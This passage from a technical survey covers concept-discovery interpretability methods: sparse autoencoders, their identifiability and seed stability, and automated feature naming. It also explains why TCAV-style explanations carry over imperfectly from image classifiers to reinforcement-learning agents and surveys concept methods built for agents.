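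A sparse autoencoder is faster to use than CRAFT because its encoder calculates all the amounts in one step, whereas CRAFT has to solve a small optimisation problem for every new image. But the encoder may miss the best amounts for a particular input, because it uses the same weights for every input.

The boundary between these methods is blurry. ICE with 10 concepts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would also produce a large dictionary, with 10,000 directions in a layer of 2,048 channels. The difference is that a sparse autoencoder learns its directions for all classes together, so "grass" can be one concept for every class that involves grass.

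Kůr and colleagues show that their guarantees also cover sparse autoencoders, including those that Anthropic's researchers applied to language models in 2023 and 2024. At the last layer, the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the rebuilt logit, even though the encoder is non-linear. Their 2026 experiments on ResNet50 compared a sparse autoencoder with PCA, NMF, *k*-means and an autoencoder with a non-linear decoder. All the theoretical bounds held, and the gap between the actual prediction error and its bound was nearly the same for every method, whether it used 5, 25 or 50 concepts. These dictionaries were far smaller than the layer, so the experiment provides little evidence about the large dictionaries for which people usually choose sparse autoencoders.

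Some newer work combines sparse autoencoders with the idea behind MCD. Kůr and colleagues cite *Subspace-aware sparse autoencoders for effective mechanistic interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026), which represents a concept as a block of numbers instead of a single number. They also cite SAEBench, a 2025 collection of tests for sparse autoencoders in language models, whose results showed that better scores on the usual technical measures don't necessarily make the concepts more useful in practice.

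## Whether discovered concepts are stable, nameable and useful

A discovery method returns a list of unlabeled directions. Before relying on the list, an analyst needs to know whether another run would produce the same directions, what each one means, and which tasks the list is useful for.

### Different directions can fit the same activations

In the earlier example, NMF recovered the wheel direction (2, 1, 0) and the police logo direction (0, 1, 2) because one picture showed the logo alone. Without that picture, NMF has only two activations, (2, 1, 0) for a wheel and (2, 2, 2) for a wheel with a logo. It can then pair the wheel direction with any of the second directions below and rebuild both activations exactly, without negative numbers. The last column uses the same class weights as before, (1, 0, 2), which give the picture with both objects a logit of 6.

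| Second direction | Amounts in the wheel picture | Amounts in the picture with both | Contributions to the logit of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 from the wheel, 4 from the second |
| (1, 1.5, 2) | 1, 0 | 0.5, 1 | 1 from the wheel, 5 from the second |
| (2, 2, 2) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 from the wheel, 6 from the second |

The wheel accounts for a third of the logit in one solution and none of it in another. Reconstruction error and completeness don't identify the correct solution, because all three score perfectly on both.

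This problem is likely to be common. Pan and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, cite a theorem that rules out a unique solution if every image containing one concept also contains another. Parts of objects often have this relationship. For example, an image that shows a bird's beak usually also shows its head. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) gives a condition that guarantees a unique solution. Roughly, each concept must be absent from enough varied images, and the directions must have a similar spread.

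One of Pan and Doshi-Velez's examples can be read as four pictures: a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a blue circle. The layer has one unit for each colour and each shape. Four directions can reconstruct its activations exactly, whether they represent the four properties, with two active in each picture, or the four whole objects, with one active in each. If all directions have length 1, the amounts in each picture add up to 2 for the properties and 1.41 for the objects. A sparse autoencoder's penalty on this total therefore favours the objects, although a person may find "red" and "square" more useful.

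Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, worked out when a method is certain to recover the true concepts. PCA does so if the concepts are uncorrelated, differ in variance and lie in perpendicular directions. Independent component analysis, which searches for directions along which the data's values are statistically independent, also works when the concepts' directions aren't perpendicular, but the concepts must be independent and at most one can be normally distributed.

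Concepts in photographs are often correlated, so the group developed two methods that instead use each concept's effect on pixels. If one concept controls a bird's wing and another its head, small changes to the two concepts affect different pixels, and an algorithm can search for directions with this property. In the group's tests, the directions found matched the known concepts up to 29 per cent better than those from competing methods. The proofs assume exactly as many concepts as the layer has dimensions, so they don't cover the large dictionaries of sparse autoencoders.

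Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that sparsity can make even a large dictionary unique. The theorem they adapt requires that no two combinations of at most *k* directions produce the same activation. The earlier dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) meets this condition for *k* = 1 but not for *k* = 2, because (2, 2) can be built in two ways.

The researchers tested the theory on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three active at a time. TopK autoencoders, which keep only the *k* largest activations, recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty. However, the researchers set *k* and the number of directions to their true values, which nobody knows for a real network.

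### Changing the random seed, the data and the number of concepts

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same language-model activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the dictionary directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same match and both cosines were at least 0.7.

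In Pythia 160M, a small language model, two autoencoders with 32,768 features each had 42 per cent of them in common. In the larger Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each had 30 per cent in common. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a run's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The overlap was smaller when the autoencoders had more features or when more features were active per input, and it grew with longer training.

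Even shared features can lead to different conclusions. The two CAVs with opposite signs in the earlier example about stripes would meet this threshold.

On real activations, Paulo and Belrose found TopK autoencoders less stable than standard ones, the reverse of the result on artificial data. Song and colleagues report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on language-model activations. This figure is an average cosine similarity, not the proportion of features shared.

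The amount of training data matters too. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B and compared each with one trained on 500 million tokens (the words and word fragments a language model reads). They used nearly the same definition of a shared feature. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that applies the limit to a batch of inputs as a whole.

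| Training tokens | Shared features, BatchTopK (%) | Shared features, standard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2 | 28 |
| 25 million | 17 | 41 |
| 50 million | 29 | 47 |

Training on far less data gave reconstruction close to that of the full run, so good reconstruction is not evidence that the individual features have settled. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the features have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights. If they did, also changing the seed could lower the overlap further.

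Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a more optimistic interpretation. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on GPT-2, an older language model. About 52 per cent of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Because the unstable features were active less often, the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones, but this still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing the stable features did.

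Many unstable features may be different axes for the same subspace, just as any two perpendicular lines can serve as axes for a sheet of paper. In an artificial test with 100 features, the 20 that lay in a single plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. In GPT-2, the main directions among one run's unstable features also described those of other runs well. This evidence is weaker because the subspaces effectively covered 59 to 65 per cent of the layer's dimensions, and subspaces that large are bound to overlap.

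If this interpretation is right, analysts should compare whole subspaces. Vielhaben and colleagues already do this for MCD concepts, using a distance that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. More training doesn't seem to remove the problem, since about 8 per cent of the GPT-2 features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

### Archetypal SAE

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, try to prevent instability by restricting where the directions can lie. Each direction must be a weighted average of real activations, with no negative weights. Since averaging over hundreds of millions of activations is impractical, the method first uses *k*-means to reduce them to 32,000 cluster centres. The dictionary is then

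*D* = *WC* + Λ.

*C* contains the centres, and each row of *W* contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. With centres at (4, 0) and (0, 4), for example, a direction could be (3, 1) but not (4, −2). The relaxed version, RA-SAE, allows a small correction Λ, because the centres don't reach the most extreme activations.

The researchers compared methods on DINOv2, an image network, using 2,000 concepts. They measured stability as the average cosine similarity between matched directions from different runs.

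| Method | Variance explained (%) | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Convex NMF | 55.5 | 0.93 |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 83.9 | 0.71 |
| TopK | 89.5 | 0.54 |
| RA-SAE | 89.3 | 0.93 |

RA-SAE was as stable as a classical factorisation and reconstructed the activations about as well as TopK. Song and colleagues worry that restrictions like RA-SAE's may limit what a dictionary can represent, but this result provides little evidence of such a limit.

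Some of the stability may come from initialisation. The published pseudocode starts each direction at a cluster centre, so runs that use the same centres start from the same dictionary. One could test how much this contributes by recomputing the centres for every run, or by giving ordinary TopK autoencoders the same starting directions. A method can also make the same mistake every time, so a stable direction isn't necessarily meaningful.

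### Naming a direction

People usually name a direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most, as in ACE's questionnaires. How these inputs are displayed affects the name. Davoodi and colleagues found that drawing a rectangle around an active region could mislead viewers. In one example, the active region was background, but the rectangle also enclosed part of the object. Davoodi and colleagues instead outlined only the areas with activation above 70 per cent.

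An image-text model such as CLIP can speed up naming. It represents images and words in the same space, so a program can choose the word closest to the images that score highest along a direction. The program can only choose from the list of words it was given, and it returns the closest one even if none fits. For text, a language model can read the passages that activate a feature and write a description without a word list.

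All three kinds of name need a test on new inputs. Paulo and Belrose gave a language model a feature's description and 200 passages, 100 that activated the feature and 100 that didn't, and the model had to identify which ones activated it. The average score for the autoencoders with 32,768 features was 0.72, where 1 is perfect.

A feature with a good name may not appear in another run. Features found in more runs tended to score better, but many found in only one run also scored well. One of these had the description "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which scored 0.87. The most similar feature in another run responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English.

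A high naming score doesn't show that the network has learned anything. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the features could still get high-scoring names. Far fewer of these features reappeared across runs than with the trained model, so stability did distinguish the two models. Names can also improve while the dictionary gets worse in other ways. When Ghosh and colleagues chose training activations that were far apart instead of choosing them at random, the naming score was higher in 79 per cent of comparisons, but reconstruction was poorer.

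A plausible name can score well even if it describes only part of what activates a direction. Suppose that 80 of the 100 images that activate a direction show police logos and the other 20 show the stripes on ambulances. If none of the 100 inactive images shows a police logo, the name "police logo" correctly classifies 80 active and 100 inactive images, a score of 0.90. Leaving out a fifth of the active images lowers the score by only 0.10. Names that are too broad can also score well. Random images rarely contain any logo, so "logo" might score as well as "police logo". A stricter test would include near misses, such as company logos on delivery vans.

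The data doesn't always contain near misses, such as a police van with a logo but no blue light. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If every police van in the data has both a logo and a blue light, a direction named "logo" may represent both. An analyst would have to edit one of them out of the photographs and check how the activation changes.

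### Detecting a known concept or finding an unknown one

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies and found that differences in their aims and experimental settings make it hard to draw conclusions about how effective these methods are. One important difference is whether the user already knows which concept to look for.

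Someone who wants to detect a known concept and has labelled examples can compute a CAV directly. A discovered feature is at a disadvantage here, as the red and blue shapes illustrate. If the dictionary contains whole objects and all four pictures are equally common, the best single feature for "red" is either "red square" or "red circle". Either one misses half of the red pictures and classifies 75 per cent of all the pictures correctly. The average activation is (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5) for red pictures and (0, 1, 0.5, 0.5) for blue ones, so the difference of means, (1, −1, 0, 0), separates them perfectly.

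Ghosh and colleagues measured how well a single feature could detect a known concept in text. In one dictionary with 16,384 features, accuracy was 76 per cent after 5 million training tokens and 81 per cent after 500 million. They compared dictionaries only with one another, not with vectors computed from labels, so the results don't show whether the dictionary was worth training for this purpose.

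Fel and colleagues made a comparison with supervised directions in image networks. For each class, they took the weights that the network's last layer had learned from labels and looked for the most similar direction in the dictionary. With 32,000 directions, the average similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, was as follows:

| Network | TopK | Best RA-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.17 | 0.56 |
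| ResNet50 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Vision transformer | 0.29 | 0.50 |

Even the best dictionaries contained only rough matches for class weights. But when a class depends on several concepts, no single concept should match its weights. For example, if a class's weights were the sum of two perpendicular concepts of equal length, a perfect dictionary would score 0.71.

The same researchers also tested whether methods could find concepts without labels. They made pictures by combining four objects from a set of 9 to 20, trained dictionaries with one direction per object, and used the labels only for scoring. For each object, they scored the direction that best showed whether it was present. Across four networks, the directions from RA-SAE were right 94 to 96 per cent of the time, compared with 81 to 83 per cent for TopK and 76 to 77 per cent for *k*-means.

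These figures make the methods look better than they are. If objects appear equally often, always answering "absent" would be right 56 per cent of the time with 9 objects and 80 per cent with 20. The researchers also gave each method the number of concepts to find. Still, RA-SAE outperforms the other methods by a large margin.

Neither benchmark shows whether the concepts help people. CRAFT's concepts did help in some of the prediction tasks described earlier, but that study didn't compare them with concepts chosen by hand. How well the concepts are separated may also matter. Leemann and colleagues cite a 2021 study of generative models in which users' understanding was closely linked to how well the model's internal representation separated different properties.

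Leemann and colleagues also show how a concept explanation can reveal a fault. A ResNet50 labelled a traffic light at night "jack-o'-lantern", and the explanation showed that darkness had contributed to the answer. They then inspected pictures of jack-o'-lanterns and found that most had dark backgrounds. If the explanation had combined darkness and the lantern into one concept, it wouldn't have suggested this cause.

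Some researchers conclude that discovery methods are best used to find concepts nobody has thought of. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper in whose title Peng, Movva and colleagues recommend using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts rather than to act on known ones. Instability is less of a drawback for this purpose because each additional run may find concepts that the others missed. Once a run suggests a fault, the analyst can collect labelled examples of it, compute a CAV by difference of means, and test the suspicion on new inputs.

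## Why classifier methods do not carry over directly to sequential decisions

Unlike a classifier's answer, which has no effect on its next input, an agent's action helps determine the next state, and its benefit may come only many steps later. Researchers still often explain agents with methods designed for classifiers. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) covers papers that use saliency maps, as well as LIME and SHAP, two popular ways of scoring input features. An analyst can also compute a TCAV score for an agent, but the score may not explain why the agent chose a particular action.

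### What carries over

An agent's network has layers and activations, as a classifier does. An analyst can collect game states that show a concept, such as "enemy nearby", add random states for comparison, and compute a CAV in the usual way. For example, researchers have looked for human chess concepts in the activations of AlphaZero, a game-playing program.

The network's output usually takes one of three forms. A policy network returns a logit for each action, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A deep Q-network returns a value for each action, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest value. If the action is a quantity, such as a steering angle, the network may return that quantity directly.

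All three outputs have gradients, so an analyst can compute the conceptual sensitivity for "left" in each state and a TCAV score over a set of states. The natural set is the states in which the agent went left, by analogy with the pictures of a class.

### An action value includes the worth of the state

Suppose that moving along a concept's CAV raises the value of "left" at a rate of 2 and the value of "right" at a rate of 3 in every state. Both actions then have a TCAV score of 1, which suggests that the concept is a reason to go left. But in a state where the two values are close, a step of length 1 along the CAV can make the agent go right:

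| | Value of left | Value of right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 10.0 | 9.5 | left |
| After the step | 12.0 | 12.5 | right |

The agent's choice depends on the difference between the values, and this difference falls at a rate of 1.

Class logits have the same problem, since a concept can raise the zebra logit and raise the horse logit even more. For action values, however, the problem follows from what the network learns to predict. *Q-learning*, a standard training method, corrects its estimate *Q* after each step by the rule

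*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

Here *r* is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, *s*′ is the next state, and α sets the size of the correction. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The target for every action includes the best value in the next state. If left and right lead to states of similar worth, both values consist mostly of that shared worth, and any concept that makes the whole situation better raises both. A classifier's target includes no next-state value, and adding the same number to all its logits changes neither the probabilities nor the usual training error, so training doesn't require the logits to have a shared part.

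An example from Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, shows the effect in a game small enough to work out by hand. The agent moves on a grid of two columns and two rows, with the goal just beyond the upper row. Each move costs 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 10. The best move is always north. The value of north is 8 in the lower row and 9 in the upper row. For the left column, the rules also give the value of moving east first:

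| Square | Value of north | Value of east | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower left | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Upper left | 9 | 8 | 1 |

Being in the upper row adds 1 to both values, so it doesn't change the preference for north. If a network represented the row as a direction, the TCAV score of "upper row" for "north" would be 1, even though the agent goes north in either row.

Beechey and colleagues used Shapley values, the method behind ConceptSHAP, to divide the value of north between the two coordinates of the agent's position. If neither coordinate is known, the expected value is 8.5, the average over the four squares. Learning that the agent is in the lower row lowers it to 8. The reduction is the same if the column is already known, so the row's Shapley value is −0.5. They conclude that these Shapley values describe the value function as a "static predictor" and not the agent's behaviour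 or performance.

The opposite error is also possible. In their noughts-and-crosses example, the agent and its opponent both play perfectly, so every game ends in a draw and every state the agent reaches has a value of 0. The Shapley values for all nine squares are then also 0, even when the opponent has two marks in a line that the agent must block. TCAV applied to this constant state value would find zero sensitivity to "opponent has two in a row". Action values would reveal the threat, because blocking is worth 0 and any other move loses and is worth −1.

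The simplest repair is to use the difference between two actions' outputs. In the first example, the sensitivity of "left minus right" is 2 − 3 = −1, and its TCAV score is 0. For a policy network, an analyst can instead use the logarithm of the action's probability. Its sensitivity is

*S*(left) − Σ π(*b*) *S*(*b*),

where *S* is the sensitivity of an action's logit, π(*b*) is the probability of action *b*, and the sum includes every action. If the rates of 2 and 3 applied to logits, and the probabilities were 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right, the result would be 2 − 2.4 = −0.4.

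With more than two actions, the answer can depend on which actions are compared. If the concept has no effect on the value of "wait", it counts against left when the alternative is right, but in favour of left when the alternative is waiting. Saulières points to research on automated planning, where explanations often answer questions of the form "why action *a* instead of action *b*?" A TCAV score for an agent also needs a specified alternative, which "why left?" doesn't provide.

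### The agent's policy selects the inputs

A class comes with a labelled set of images that exists independently of the network. The states an agent visits depend on its policy, its starting position and, in many games, its opponent. Suppose a concept's sensitivity is positive in states 1 and 2 and negative in state 3. The same network, started from two different places, might visit these states at different rates:

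| State | Sensitivity | Visits from the first start (%) | Visits from the second start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | 45 | 10 |
| 2 | positive | 45 | 10 |
| 3 | negative | 10 | 80 |
| **TCAV score** | | **0.9** | **0.2** |

The score falls from 0.9 to 0.2 even though the network's response at each state is unchanged. An analyst who computed the scores before and after further training could mistake the fall for evidence that the agent had learned to respond differently to the concept, when it had only learned to visit different states.

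A TCAV score depends on the inputs used to compute it. The analyst picks the pictures for a classifier, but an agent's own actions affect which states it visits, so the states in which a concept matters most can be rare in the sample. For example, an agent that has learned to keep away from cliffs may be close to one in only 1 of every 1,000 states. Even if "cliff ahead" strongly lowers the preference for walking forward in all of those states, they can change the TCAV score by at most 0.001, although the concept may have shaped the agent's whole route.

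Successive states in a game are similar, so 10,000 states from ten games provide much less information than 10,000 unrelated pictures. If an agent spends 900 steps stuck against a wall in one game, that incident makes up 9 per cent of the states and can move the score by 0.09. TCAV's significance test would not detect this, because it varies only the comparison examples. An analyst can reduce the problem by computing a score for each game and checking how much the scores vary.

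The remaining choice is how to weight the states. Beechey and colleagues weight them by how often the policy visits them. To find the probability of an action *a* when only some features *C* of the state *s* are known, they average over the states *s*′ that the agent might be in:

π_C(*a* | *s*) = Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*_C) π(*a* | *s*′).

Here *p*(*s*′ | *s*_C) is the probability that an agent following its policy is in state *s*′, given the known features. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) uses the same weighting. Earlier work often applied the SHAP software directly to agents. Beechey and colleagues object that the software treats features as independent, so it can combine feature values that never occur together, such as coordinates that place the agent inside a wall.

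Weighting states by how often the agent visits them describes its normal behavior, but makes two agents hard to compare, since their scores can differ simply because they take different routes. An analyst can instead compute both scores on one shared set of states. This isolates the networks' responses, but the set may include states that one agent never reaches and for which training has hardly shaped its output. Reporting separate scores for groups of states, such as those near a cliff and those far from it, avoids choosing a single weighting.

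### Changing an activation does not change the world

Suppose an agent in a corridor is twenty steps from a locked door with a reward of 10 behind it. With a discount factor of 0.99, that reward is worth 10 × 0.99²⁰, or about 8.2, at the agent's current position. A network that estimates values accurately assigns walking to the door a value of about 8.2 if the agent has a key and 0 if it doesn't.

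An analyst who moves the activation along the CAV for "has key" might raise the estimate from 0 to 8.2. This shows that the network's estimate depends on the key, but the agent still doesn't have it. The table compares this change with two others, assuming that the CAV exactly reproduces the key's effect on the activation.

| Change | Estimated value of walking to the door | Reward the agent collects |
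|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Activation moved towards "has key" for one step | 8.2 | 0 |
| Activation moved towards "has key" at every step | 8.2 | 0 |
| Agent given a key in the game | 8.2 | 10 |

If the change lasts one step, the next state again shows an agent without a key, so a network without memory returns to its original estimates. If the analyst repeats the change at every step, the agent may walk to the door and get stuck there. The analyst can measure what the key is worth in the game only by making the last change and letting the game continue. The estimate is the same in the last three rows, so a TCAV score based on it cannot distinguish them.

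Delays also make it harder to choose which concept to test. An agent that needs keys to open doors may learn only that picking up keys leads to more reward, without representing doors at all when it sees a key. A TCAV test of "door" would then correctly find no effect on the action "pick up", even though the need to open doors explains why training produced this behaviour.

### Concepts that last several steps

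Some concepts can only be defined by a series of states and actions. *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) gives "rotate wrist" and "bend arm" as examples. A single picture of a half-bent arm looks the same whether the arm is bending or straightening, so a network that receives only that picture has identical activations in both cases, and no CAV can separate them. ACE's image segments cannot help either, because each segment comes from a single image.

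Networks that receive several recent frames, or have a memory, can represent movement. The concept examples then have to be short sequences, and the analyst has to decide at which step to record the activation. A plan may be harder to capture than a movement, because the same move can serve different plans. Das and colleagues, who set out requirements for concepts in sequential decisions, leave such cases to future work, giving the example of a pawn move that lets a player take a rook two moves later.

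Few methods explain whole sequences. Saulières counted 176 works that explain an agent's policy, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain sequences of interactions. He suggests this reflects the influence of research on classifiers, which mostly explains either one decision or the whole model.

### What video classification adds

Video classifiers show that concept methods can handle time, at least over short periods. *Spatial-temporal Concept based Explanation of 3D ConvNets* (Ji, Wang and Kato, 2023) extends ACE from images to videos. Its method, STCE, cuts each video into *supervoxels*, regions that span several frames, such as a swinging arm or the wheel of a moving car. It then removes near-duplicates and otherwise follows ACE, with 25 groups per class.

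The researchers tested three networks on ten kinds of action from a large video collection. For the class "bending back", the two concepts with the highest scores, 0.94 and 0.89, showed body parts and the bending movement. The two with the lowest scores, 0.25 and 0.26, showed mostly background. To check the ranking, the researchers gave the networks videos that contained only five concepts, or videos with five concepts removed.

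| Network | Accuracy on whole videos (%) | Only the top five concepts | Only the lowest five | Without the top five | Without the lowest five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | 79.6 | 58.5 | 52.3 | 43.5 | 47.7 |
| R3D | 75.6 | 46.7 | 41.5 | 24.4 | 28.1 |
| I3D | 85.6 | 61.9 | 55.8 | 41.9 | 46.3 |

The top concepts mattered more in every comparison, but only by about 4 to 6 percentage points, or 18 to 30 of the 480 test videos. Ji and colleagues emphasise that removing the top five concepts reduced R3D's accuracy to about 30 per cent of its original level. Removing the lowest five reduced it to 37 per cent, so most of the loss came from removing large parts of the video, whatever their rank.

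The ranking was more informative on a second collection of low-resolution videos showing six actions, when the researchers used fewer segments and only 15 groups. Removing the top five concepts lowered C3D's accuracy from 91 to 60 per cent, while removing the lowest five lowered it to 72 per cent. As in ACE, a CAV may partly represent the grey padding. It may also represent differences between video collections, because the comparison videos come from a different collection.

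A concept in STCE can include movement, which a single picture cannot show. But the videos are already recorded, so labeling the first 16 frames "boxing" does not change the next frame, whereas an agent's choice to turn left or right changes what it sees next. Each video also has one correct label, while an agent may have two equally good actions. The networks in this study received clips of only 16 frames, which is too short to include both a key and a door twenty steps away.

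More recent work on other video networks has the same limitation. In *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024) search for concepts in transformers that process video, and they describe concepts that change over time as particularly difficult to identify.

### Behaviour, predictions and outcomes

In an extended version of their framework, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish three things that an explanation of an agent can be about:

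- **Behaviour** is the agent's choice of action in a given state.
- **Predictions** are estimates of what will follow, such as action values.
- **Outcomes** are the actual consequences, such as the reward the agent collects.

They argue that earlier uses of Shapley values often confused behaviour, outcomes and predictions, and did not explain outcomes. They consider outcomes perhaps the most important difference between agents and ordinary classifiers. By the same division, TCAV concerns behaviour when applied to a policy's logits and predictions when applied to action values, but it does not measure outcomes in either case.

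In an example from their 2023 paper, an agent reaches a junction where both roads lead to its destination equally quickly. It turns left if it observes a road sign and right otherwise. The sign fully explains the turn but does not affect how well the agent does. A high TCAV score for "road sign" would therefore correctly explain the agent's behaviour, but it would not be evidence that the agent needs the sign to perform well.

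Beechey and colleagues explain outcomes by asking how performance would change if the agent could not observe a feature. In the grid game, their method assigns zero contribution to both coordinates, because the agent would go north and earn the same reward without observing them. The same idea could apply to a concept, but the analyst would have to remove the concept throughout a game and let the agent respond at each step.

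### The case that the gap is small

At each step, an agent's network turns an input into an output, just as a classifier does. It can use only its current input and memory. If the current state contains everything relevant about the past, as the standard theory of reinforcement learning assumes, even an ideal agent needs nothing more to choose well. On this view, the activation at a single step contains all the information behind the action, so a method that explains a classifier's decision should also explain an agent's.

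Beechey and colleagues partly support this view. They accept that Shapley values applied to a policy show how features contribute to the agent's decision, even though the values give no information about performance. *SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* also treats the policy's output as the quantity to explain.

The output and input-set problems also affect classifiers to some extent, and both have fairly simple remedies. An analyst can test the difference between two actions and specify which states the score covers. In a short task where the reward comes immediately and the action does not affect the next state, an agent is hardly different from a classifier.

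This is a good argument for using TCAV to study what makes a network rank one action above another in a given state. The consequences of an action still have to be tested in the environment, because the network's estimates can be wrong. The argument also applies to a concept such as a manoeuvre only if the network represents that manoeuvre when it selects an action.

There is little evidence on how much these differences matter to people who use explanations of agents. Saulières surveyed 238 papers on explaining agents and found that only 55 compared their method's explanations with those of another method for agents, and only 55 included a user study.

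## Concept methods built for agents

Some researchers have designed concept methods for agents from the start. Two of these methods explain an action by its effects in the game, without examining the agent's activations. Other studies search the activations, as TCAV does, but include concepts about future moves.

### Conditions and costs learned from a simulator

In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) answer users who ask why an agent didn't choose a different plan. In their version of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to get past a skull to reach a key, and it plans to jump over the skull at a total cost of 20. If a user asks why the agent doesn't walk left instead, the system replies that it can do so only when there is no skull on the left. If the user asks why it doesn't attack the skull, the system replies that attacking with a skull on the left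 costs at least 500.

In this method, a concept is a fact that is true or false in a game state, such as "skull on the left". The user supplies a list of these facts, and a classifier learns to recognise each one from examples. The method also needs the two plans and a simulator of the game, and returns either a missing condition or a set of lower bounds on costs.

To find the missing condition, the program lists every concept that is absent from the state where the user's plan fails. It then samples nearby states by random walks and tries the failed action in each. If the action works without a concept, that concept can't be a condition for it. Suppose the failing state lacks "no skull on the left", "on a ladder" and "holding the key". If walking left works in one sampled state without a ladder and in another without the key, only "no skull on the left" remains. If no concept remains, the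 program reports that the user's vocabulary can't explain the failure, a warning that TCAV doesn't give.

A concept may also survive by chance because it is present almost everywhere, so Sreedharan and colleagues calculate a probability for each explanation. A true condition is present in every state where the action works, while an irrelevant concept is present with its ordinary frequency *p*. With perfect classifiers, independent samples and even odds at the start, the probability that the concept is a condition after *n* such states is 1/(1 + *p*ⁿ). After five states, the probability is 0.9997 for a concept with a frequency of 0.2, but only 0.51 for one with a frequency of 0.99. "No skull on the left" is true in most of the game, and the system's confidence in the correct conditions on the first screen was only slightly above 0.5.

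The program records the lowest cost it observes for an action in states that contain a given concept. It then adds these lower bounds along the user's plan to show that the total exceeds the cost of the agent's plan. If the sampling misses a cheaper state, the bound will be too high.

The researchers tested four failing alternatives in Montezuma's Revenge and several variants of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The search found the correct condition or cost in every case. Students unfamiliar with the research suggested the Sokoban concepts, which makes the result more convincing than if the researchers had picked them all.

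In a first user study, 19 of 20 people preferred an explanation that named the missing condition to one that named only the failed action. For costs, the main text gives 16 of 20 as preferring the concept explanation, but the appendix gives 14, which would not differ significantly from chance in a two-sided test (*p* = 0.12).

A second study measured whether the explanations helped people play a Sokoban variant in which the player must turn on a switch before pushing the box. Whenever a participant made an invalid move, the game restarted and showed an explanation. The 23 people who saw which condition was missing took an average of 44 seconds to finish, compared with 134 seconds for the 25 who saw a saliency map. But the concept explanation told participants the rule they needed, while the map only highlighted the area around the switch. The study is good evidence that a stated rule helps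 people learn a game, though it doesn't test whether they understood an agent.

The method handles two difficulties of sequential decisions well. It compares the agent's plan with a specified alternative, and it finds the consequences by running the simulator, so it doesn't depend on a network's estimate of them. But the explanation describes the game and doesn't show how the agent chose its action. An agent that jumps over the skull for a poor reason, such as a habit of jumping at that spot, would get the same explanation as one that recognises the danger. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent reasons correctly from its model of the task, and they warn that an explanation could otherwise create undeserved trust. Their experiments cover only deterministic games and concepts visible in a single state, although they outline extensions to random outcomes and to concepts that depend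 on a trajectory.

### State2Explanation

Das and colleagues wanted concepts that say more about the agent's goal than conditions and costs do. They set three requirements, which they illustrate with chess:

- **It belongs to human knowledge of the task.** "Capturing a queen" qualifies, but "higher Q-value" does not.
- **It relates to the goal.** "King safety" qualifies because the aim is checkmate, while "knight on a4" says nothing about the aim by itself.
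- **It applies to many pairs of states and actions.** "Checkmate" qualifies, but a list of every piece's position does not.

The State2Explanation method takes a move, represented by the states before and after it, and returns a sentence such as "Play column 4 because it provides center dominance". The researchers tested it on Connect 4, where players drop counters into columns and try to get four in a row, and on Lunar Lander, where the player fires engines to land a spacecraft.

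The method relies on a *joint embedding*, which places moves and sentences in the same space. One network turns a move into a short list of numbers, and another turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Training minimises the average of

(‖*m* − *e*‖ − *y*)²,

where *m* is the point for the move, *e* is the point for the sentence, and *y* is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. Matching pairs therefore move together, and mismatched pairs move towards a distance of 1. A pair at a distance of 0.3 has a loss of 0.09 if it matches and 0.49 if it doesn't. To explain a new move, the program returns the nearest sentence.

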